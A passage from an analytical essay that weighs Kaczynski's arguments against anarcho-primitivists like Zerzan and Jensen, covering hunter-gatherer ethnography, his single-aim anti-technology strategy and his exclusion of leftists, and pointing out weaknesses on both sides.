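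Kaczynski argues that nothing supports the belief that most societies before farming had full equality between the sexes, whether or not one accepts the evidence from recent peoples. Without that evidence, we know almost nothing about relations between the sexes in prehistory, because bones and tools reveal so little about them. Anyone who accepts it, with reservations, has to accept a significant degree of male dominance.

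The first half of this argument is sound, and it also counts against Zerzan's inferences from canine teeth and stone tools. The second half is hasty, because contact may have made men more dominant in some places and less dominant in others, apparently including among the Yir Yoront. So even if the reports describe recent life accurately, we can't tell from them which way to correct for prehistory. And if contact makes the reports unreliable about marriage, it also makes them unreliable about everything else in the essay, including working hours, fights, and the freedom and calm that Kaczynski himself admired.

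Kaczynski also underestimated how much contact had affected one of his main examples. He thought the Sirionó came closer to a "pure" hunter-gatherer culture than the Ju/'hoansi, the Mbuti or the Inuit. But Mann explains in *Holmberg's Mistake a New Look at America in 1491* that smallpox and influenza had swept through Sirionó villages in the 1920s, and that their population had fallen from at least three thousand to fewer than 150 by the time Holmberg arrived. White ranchers were taking their land, and the Bolivian army was hunting them down and putting them in prison camps, from which they were sent to forced labor on the ranches. The people Holmberg traveled with were in hiding, but he took them for a remnant of the Stone Age.

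This idea was not new when Kaczynski wrote. In *The Yuqui Connection*, Stearman (1984) compared the Sirionó with the Yuquí, a related people who had only recently come under outside control, to test the theory that the Sirionó had lost much of an earlier culture. Kaczynski mentions that the Sirionó might be the remnant of an older population and that some of their diseases probably came from Europe. He doesn't mention the epidemics of the 1920s or the camps, but he had no library to hand, so he may not have known of them.

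Without the Sirionó, the essay loses its example of the longest working week and some of its most memorable stories, including one in which a man lost in the dark calls for help for half an hour while his relatives ignore him. Holmberg's observations may be accurate, and Mann still considers them valuable, but people who have lost nearly everyone they knew and are hiding from soldiers are a poor guide to how hunter-gatherers normally treat each other. This problem doesn't affect the correction of Sahlins, which rests on Lee's data, or the evidence about Aboriginal women.

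### Violence, sharing and rank

Kaczynski easily finds examples of hunter-gatherers killing each other. Two bands of Aboriginal Tasmanians fought a deadly battle after one failed to bring the shells it had promised in exchange for ochre. Andaman Islanders raided other bands and shot everyone who could not escape except the uninjured children, whom they took away to adopt. Prehistoric rock paintings in eastern Spain show groups of men fighting with bows.

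But he also reports that intentional killing within the group was almost unknown among the Sirionó, and that Turnbull's books mention no homicide among the Mbuti apart from infanticide. After reading the earlier ethnographer Paul Schebesta, Kaczynski came to suspect that Turnbull had made the Mbuti look too attractive. He still relied on Turnbull's reports of beatings and quarrels, because a friendly witness would be more likely to understate them. That is reasonable, but Turnbull may have left out killings for the same reason, so their absence from his books is weak evidence that there were none.

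Allen says the archaeological record shows that primal people "never went to war", and a little later that war was "all but non-existent" in the Palaeolithic. He offers no evidence for either statement. Kaczynski's examples refute the idea that hunter-gatherers were always peaceful, but neither man gives a rate of killing, so neither can say whether life was more or less violent before farming than after it.

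Kaczynski shows that sharing among hunter-gatherers often came with strict rules and a lot of arguing. Mbuti women hid part of the catch under the leaves of their roofs, and the Ju/'hoansi quarreled bitterly over badly divided meat. He asks why people would fight over food if it was so easy to get. But by his own account the sharing rules applied mainly to meat, and people can quarrel over meat while having plenty of plants to eat. Some of his evidence for competition comes from the Cheyenne, who raced horses and shot guns, even though he warns against judging the past by people with modern rifles.

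Kaczynski compares these rules with taxes and wages, a comparison Allen calls ludicrous. Allen reads it as praise for modern society, but Kaczynski is being sarcastic about the idea that hunter-gatherers shared out of pure kindness. He adds that modern society demands far more cooperation than any band did, and has to enforce it with the threat of jail or job loss.

The essay is weaker against the primitivists on property and chiefs. Individual Mbuti could own termite hills, which supplied food, and some Aboriginal Australians owned fruit trees, so private property did exist. But nomads could keep only what they could carry, and Kaczynski knows of none who became rich enough to dominate others. The Mbuti ridiculed or shunned anyone who tried to take charge. Kaczynski finds powerful chiefs in parts of Australia and Tasmania but concludes that social hierarchy was slight or absent in many or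 most nomadic societies, which is a large part of what Zerzan believes.

Hunter-gatherers could also be cruel to animals. The Mbuti sometimes singed the feathers off live birds, and they kicked their hunting dogs. Kaczynski concludes that people who take hunter-gatherers as their social ideal should not ally themselves with the animal-rights movement.

### What Kaczynski concedes

Kaczynski says he feels that the sexes should have equal status. He also doesn't think modern workers are better off than hunter-gatherers. An American with a 40-hour job still has to shop, do laundry and fill out tax forms, while the Ju/'hoansi figure already includes much of the housework. He therefore concedes much of what Sahlins claimed, since he thinks at least some nomadic hunter-gatherers probably had more leisure than employed Americans do.

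But Kaczynski thinks leisure is the wrong measure, and that primitivists who boast about it are still judging life by the values of the civilization they reject. He believes hunter-gatherers' work was good by the standard of the power process, because it took skill and effort, met the needs of people they knew, and left them free of a boss.

Kaczynski also believes that nomadic hunter-gatherers had more personal autonomy in some critically important respects, and suffered less from chronic stress, anxiety and depression. He holds these claims to a much lower standard of evidence than Zerzan's claim of equality, for which he insisted on concrete facts from eyewitnesses. He puts off discussing stress to another occasion. He bases his view that boredom is largely a product of civilization mostly on his own years in the woods, and admits that he cannot prove it.

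Allen concludes that Kaczynski opposed anarcho-primitivists rather than anarcho-primitivism. This reading has considerable support. Kaczynski calls the arrival of civilization "a great disaster" and says at least some nomadic hunter-gatherers show that true freedom is possible. But Zerzan also appealed to their leisure and to equality between the sexes. Kaczynski thought the leisure was exaggerated and irrelevant, and he did not know of "a single unarguable example" of full equality.

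## Why did Kaczynski want a movement against technology alone, and what do primitivists answer?

Kaczynski shared much with the primitivists, but he wanted a movement that kept away from them and from equality as a cause. His reasons were mostly strategic, starting with a rule in his manifesto that revolutionaries must have no other goal until they have destroyed the industrial system.

### The case for a single aim

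Kaczynski thinks other goals would draw attention and energy away from the fight against technology. His more important reason is that people with a second goal will be tempted to use technology to reach it. He holds that the parts of the technological system can't be separated, so anyone who keeps some of it ends up keeping most of it.

Kaczynski's example is social justice. He assumes it would not come about spontaneously, so the revolutionaries would have to enforce it. To do that they would need central organization, which depends on fast long-distance transport and communication and the industries that support them. They would also need modern farming and manufacturing to feed and clothe the poor. They would end up keeping most of what they had set out to destroy. He compares the human race with technology to an alcoholic with a barrel of wine who tells himself that one little drink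 won't hurt.

This argument is stronger than Kaczynski's psychology of leftists because it doesn't depend on anyone's hidden motives. It works against a plan to guarantee everyone on Earth a decent living, but not against equality on a small scale, since by his own account some hunter-gatherer bands shared meat and kept would-be chiefs in check without central organization. A movement could hope for that kind of equality after industry had gone, without long-distance communication, though it couldn't guarantee it everywhere.

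In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), Kaczynski also argued that a movement should choose a single, clear, concrete objective whose consequences will be irreversible. He had explained in the manifesto why he thought the end of industry would be hard to reverse. After Rome fell, a village smith could still make steel by Roman methods, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair and nobody rebuilt them. Most modern technology is like the aqueducts because it depends on large organizations. If people lost it for a generation, he expected that they would take centuries to recover it, since they would need "tools to make tools to make tools".

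Kaczynski didn't claim that the end of industrial society would last forever, and he saw no use in worrying about what people might do in 500 or 1,000 years. But for it to last even a few centuries, industry would have to collapse nearly everywhere at about the same time, because a country that kept its factories could dominate the rest. He admitted that he couldn't be sure this would happen. He thought the risk was worth taking because he saw little difference between a democratic industrial system and one run by dictators.

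### Why leftists had to stay out

Kaczynski warns in his manifesto that leftists, as he defines them, join rebellious movements because they need a cause, and then replace the movement's goals with their own. He thinks they will never give up technology, because the united or planned society they want depends on it and because it gives them collective power, though they may oppose it while other people control it. He compares them to the Bolsheviks, who opposed censorship and the secret police until they took power and then built harsher versions of both. He adds that Robespierre, the Spanish communists and Castro all worked with other revolutionaries and later double-crossed them.

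Kaczynski expects readers to object that they know leftists who don't fit his description of leftists. He grants that many, perhaps most, are decent and fairly tolerant. But he argues that the most power-hungry people rise to the top of a movement, and the gentler ones go along because they need to believe in it.

These examples are a good reason to choose allies carefully, but they don't show what leftists who oppose industry would do in power, because the Bolsheviks never opposed it. Kaczynski's closest evidence is a newspaper clipping about the German Greens, which he sent to Derrick Jensen in November 1998 as proof that such people care more about power than about the environment. But the Greens weren't trying to end industrial society either. Ambitious people can also take over any movement, including Kaczynski's. When Jensen asked about this, Kaczynski called it "probably the hardest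 question of all" and said there was no way to guarantee that leaders wouldn't become dictators.

In his letters to Jensen, Kaczynski applied the argument to particular people. Jensen had sent him *Listening to the Land*, a book of interviews with environmental thinkers. Kaczynski replied on 7 September 1998 with three propositions on which he believed he and Jensen agreed: all modern technology must go, whatever the consequences; a managed wilderness is not a wilderness; and human control over other human beings must be as small as possible.

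He then complained that most of the people in the book said much more about cooperation than about ending industry. He argued that the industrial system already depends on cooperation, because it needs people to go to work every day and follow orders, and that human nature also includes self-assertion, so anyone committed to cooperation would eventually have to force it on people. The Russian Communists, he wrote, had expected everyone to behave like good socialists once capitalism was gone, and used force when they didn't. He thought leftists would manage wilderness in the same way. Some animal-rights activists wanted to control deer numbers by tranquilizing the deer with darts and giving them contraceptives, which he considered a deeper intrusion on nature than hunting.

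Kaczynski suggested that Jensen ask everyone he interviewed whether they would eliminate all modern technology even if that released "unfortunate human impulses such as aggression, competitiveness, or male dominance". He expected that it would release them. In November he wrote that a collapse would probably lead to fighting over food, and that men tend to take the lead in a fight.

Jensen accepted the first proposition but wanted to go back further, to before clocks, and to eliminate civilization along with the mindset that had created technology. He also thought that cooperating with a tyrant was quite different from cooperating with salmon. He responded to Kaczynski's question by saying that modern technology was already making aggression and male dominance worse. That may be true, but Kaczynski had asked what Jensen would accept.

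But the question has a flaw too. Male dominance is a form of control over other human beings, which, under his third proposition, should be minimized. Kaczynski was asking people to rank his first proposition above his third, and a feminist could do that while still opposing male dominance. The question would identify people who want to keep technology for the sake of equality, but it gives no reason to exclude anyone else who cares about equality.

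### Grievances on a sinking ship

Kaczynski turned the argument into a fable in *Ship of Fools* (1999). A captain and his mates, vain about their seamanship, keep sailing north into the icebergs. The passengers and crew complain about low wages, too few blankets for the women, unequal pay for a Mexican sailor and the kicking of the ship's dog. The cabin boy agrees that they have good reason to complain but says the ship must turn south or everyone will drown. The officers make small concessions, and the passengers celebrate, then start complaining again the next morning. When the cabin boy loses his temper and calls their grievances petty, they call him a fascist, and the ship continues north until it sinks.

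The fable is effective because the passengers lose nothing by turning the ship round. Kaczynski knew that his revolution would kill a great many people, so in a more faithful version the cabin boy would ask most of the passengers to go overboard. He told Jensen that a movement concerned with saving lives would try to rescue the system just when it was about to collapse, and that the human race would "have to pass through fire". Jensen mostly agreed, but he warned that people who commit atrocities first convince themselves that they are doing good.

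In an essay reprinted in *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski argues that the system benefits when people rebel against racism or sexism, because it needs an orderly population and the talents of every group. Nobody plans this. An editor, for example, considers what readers, advertisers and other powerful people will think, and covers moderate feminism sympathetically and militias with hostility. People who might have become revolutionaries absorb these attitudes and put their anger into reforms.

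Kaczynski admits that the trick sometimes backfires. Activists who have learned to hate violence oppose wars that the system wants to fight, and some try to end the animal experiments it needs. These exceptions weaken his argument more than he allows, because they show that ordinary moral values can bring people into real conflict with the system. He also offers no evidence that people who campaign against racism would otherwise have tried to overthrow industry.

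### Why a false picture of the past mattered

Kaczynski's attack on the primitivists' picture of hunter-gatherers was part of this strategy. He explained the connection in *Letter to a Turkish anarchist*, a reply to questions from the editor of a small magazine. He seems to have written it during his quarrel with Zerzan, in October 2003, since Fleming quotes one of its sentences from a letter of that date.

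The letter gives four reasons why green anarchism can't be an effective revolutionary movement. Green anarchists' other causes use up energy, and they attract leftists, who divert still more of it. These causes also conflict with the aim of ending civilization, because women and gay people often lacked equality in primitive societies, and anyone whose goal is to secure their rights would do better to keep modern civilization. Finally, the myth of an easy, gentle past attracts dreamy, impractical people who prefer fantasy to action.

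The third reason is a serious challenge to Zerzan if Kaczynski has the facts right. But the evidence on hunter-gatherers is mixed, and some of their societies seem to have been fairly equal, so a primitivist can take those as the model.

Kaczynski feared that green anarchism would end up like early Christianity. In his account, Christianity began as a movement for social revolution as well as a religion, but the Christians made a deal with the emperor Constantine and joined the power structure of Rome. He also likened the primitive utopia to Eden, the rise of civilization to the Fall, the revolution to Judgment Day and veganism to fasting in Lent. He said green anarchism might be "worse than useless", because young people who might have become real revolutionaries join it and waste their potential.

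The parallels are entertaining, but Kaczynski doesn't show that believing in Eden made the Christians any readier to sell out to Constantine. Christianity also spread widely and lasted, so its history could equally suggest that a myth helps a movement.

He made a better argument in his letters to Jensen, where he wrote that propaganda may attract more people but "strict truthfulness" attracts better ones. Someone who joins because they believe hunter-gatherers worked three hours a day has a reason to leave when they learn that this is false. He also didn't think a movement needed the myth. The manifesto offers wild nature as an ideal partly because nature takes care of itself and nobody has to design a utopia for its sake.

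In *Does the Unabomber Have Any Relevance to Anarchism*, Slade accuses Kaczynski of treating hierarchy among tribal peoples as natural and therefore "neutral or good". This is unfair on the subject of women, since Kaczynski says in his letter to the Turkish anarchist that gender equality is not wrong, only irrelevant to ending technological civilization. But he does reason this way about violence, which he calls a natural part of human life and therefore not wrong in itself.

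### What the primitivists and other anarchists answer

Fleming also found the strategic argument in the prison correspondence. In December 2001 Kaczynski told Zerzan that if he cared more about the rights of women, black people, gay people and animals than about ending the technological system, he should leave technology "to the people who are serious about it". Zerzan took up the point on 18 March 2003, during their exchange about sexual equality, writing that any "single-issue-ism" needs fundamental criticism because forms of oppression are connected.

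Fleming's comparison of Kaczynski with green anarchists shows how little he and Zerzan had in common. Kaczynski's writings lack words that anarchists use constantly, such as "mutual aid", "domination" and "solidarity". He targeted technology alone, whereas green anarchists oppose civilization, in which they also include racism, sexism and colonialism. Fleming concludes that Kaczynski was definitely a primitivist but never an anarcho-primitivist.

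Zerzan's theory of history strengthens his reply. He holds that division of labor and domestication came first and that industry grew out of them. If so, ending industry would leave farms, herds and whoever rules the people who work them. Domination would survive, and there would still be reason to fight for equality.

Kaczynski's letter to the Turkish anarchist supports this more than he seems to notice. In it he equates the problem of civilization with the problem of technology, counts plows and domesticated animals as technology, and says that where the technology exists, civilization will probably develop sooner or later. But he expected people to live by plows and farm animals after the collapse, so by his own reasoning kings and empires could return.

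Kaczynski argues that rulers without fast communications have much less control over villages, so pushing technology back even partway is worth doing. He told Jensen that civilization should go too, "if possible", but that even getting rid of industry would be very difficult. The primitivists have no good reply. If industry is hard to end, agriculture must be harder, and it is difficult to imagine how anyone would end language or number.

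Other anarchists objected to the kind of revolution he proposed. Fleming quotes the editors of *Green Anarchist*, who found it "unpleasantly elitist", and a writer named Iain, who thought it might be revolutionary but "is not anarchism". Leigh Starcross called Kaczynski's actions worthless because they came from "a partial critique of power". The manifesto does give the leading role to a small, committed minority. Anarchists consider a revolution a failure if a few people seize control, even to free everyone else.

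Jensen defended partial campaigns on practical grounds. By August 1999 Kaczynski seemed to doubt that Jensen wanted to bring down technological society. Jensen replied that dismantling a huge machine takes both people who see the whole of it and people who tug at single parts. He filed appeals against timber sales and campaigned to remove dams while wanting the entire system gone. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that partial campaigns are a distraction, but it doesn't address Kaczynski's other worry, that successful reforms help the system survive.

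### Could such a movement win support?

Kaczynski didn't expect a majority to support the revolution. If a green party won control of Congress and shrank the economy, he argued, voters would blame it for unemployment and shortages and vote it out. He therefore thought revolutionaries should avoid taking power until most people already saw the industrial system as a failure. Even then, people would want to know how they would eat, and he had no program to offer them.

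Bringing down the food supply would be hard to reconcile with Kaczynski's idea of freedom as control over one's own life-and-death decisions, because a minority would be making such a decision for billions of people who had no say in it.

Kaczynski did care about what came afterwards. When Jensen worried that bigots and fascists might take over a revolution, Kaczynski said there was no simple answer, but that opponents of technology would have to attract more and better people than their rivals. He wanted members of every race and ethnic group in the leadership, although he advised against preaching about it. In a 2020 essay that Fleming quotes, he wrote that "racial and cultural blending must be promoted". He justified this social aim on the grounds that it would help the main one. Zerzan could defend feminism in the same way, since a movement that women distrust is weaker.

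Kaczynski's 2020 essay, "Ecofascism: An Aberrant Branch of Leftism", also stretched the word "leftism" to cover ecofascists, complaining that they and ordinary leftists were both fixated on race. The manifesto had already described "crypto-leftists", who hide their leftism and work quietly. Kaczynski could treat leftists' support for technology as confirmation of his theory and dismiss their opposition as lasting only until they gained power, so it is hard to think of anything a suspected leftist could do to prove him wrong.

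If both feminists and white nationalists count as leftists, "leftist" means little more than a person with some other cause, and "exclude leftists" just repeats the rule about a single aim. That rule doesn't depend on Kaczynski's psychological account of leftists. Fleming gives it some support, observing that green anarchists might favor new technologies if they believed these would promote equality and harmony with nature. But this hardly applies to Zerzan, who objects to division of labor itself and so would have to oppose any technology that needs specialists, however fairly people shared its benefits.

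### Who took up each position

In 2011, the Mexican group Individualists Tending towards the Wild began claiming responsibility for bomb attacks on scientists. Its early statements borrowed heavily from Kaczynski, including his hostility to leftists. It later gave up on revolution but kept his contempt for other radicals, which the goal of revolution was supposed to justify. Zerzan publicly rejected the group.

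Kaczynski had some admirers he didn't want. Fleming reports that the ecofascist writer Pentti Linkola praised his "planned, thoughtful model for an alternative society", although Kaczynski refused to plan one. Kaczynski wrote the 2020 essay because such support alarmed him. In 2018, he had told a correspondent that nationalist goals were "the goals only of fools".

Allen, in *The Woods*, sides with Kaczynski against what he calls the "pernicious philosophy of leftists such as John Zerzan", and mentions Zerzan's support for trans rights. Jensen instead helped found Deep Green Resistance, an environmental group that wants to bring down industrial civilization. Fleming notes that the group has argued for lethal violence but doesn't seem to have carried any out.

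Kaczynski also lost followers because he was strict about allies. John Jacobi, a former associate, says that Kaczynski renounced him, "as he does often", and that he, Jacobi, then worked with Kaczynski's associates in Spain. By 2016 *Fifth Estate*, the Detroit paper that had printed some of the earliest primitivist essays, was condemning Kaczynski's "fascistic comments" about the left.
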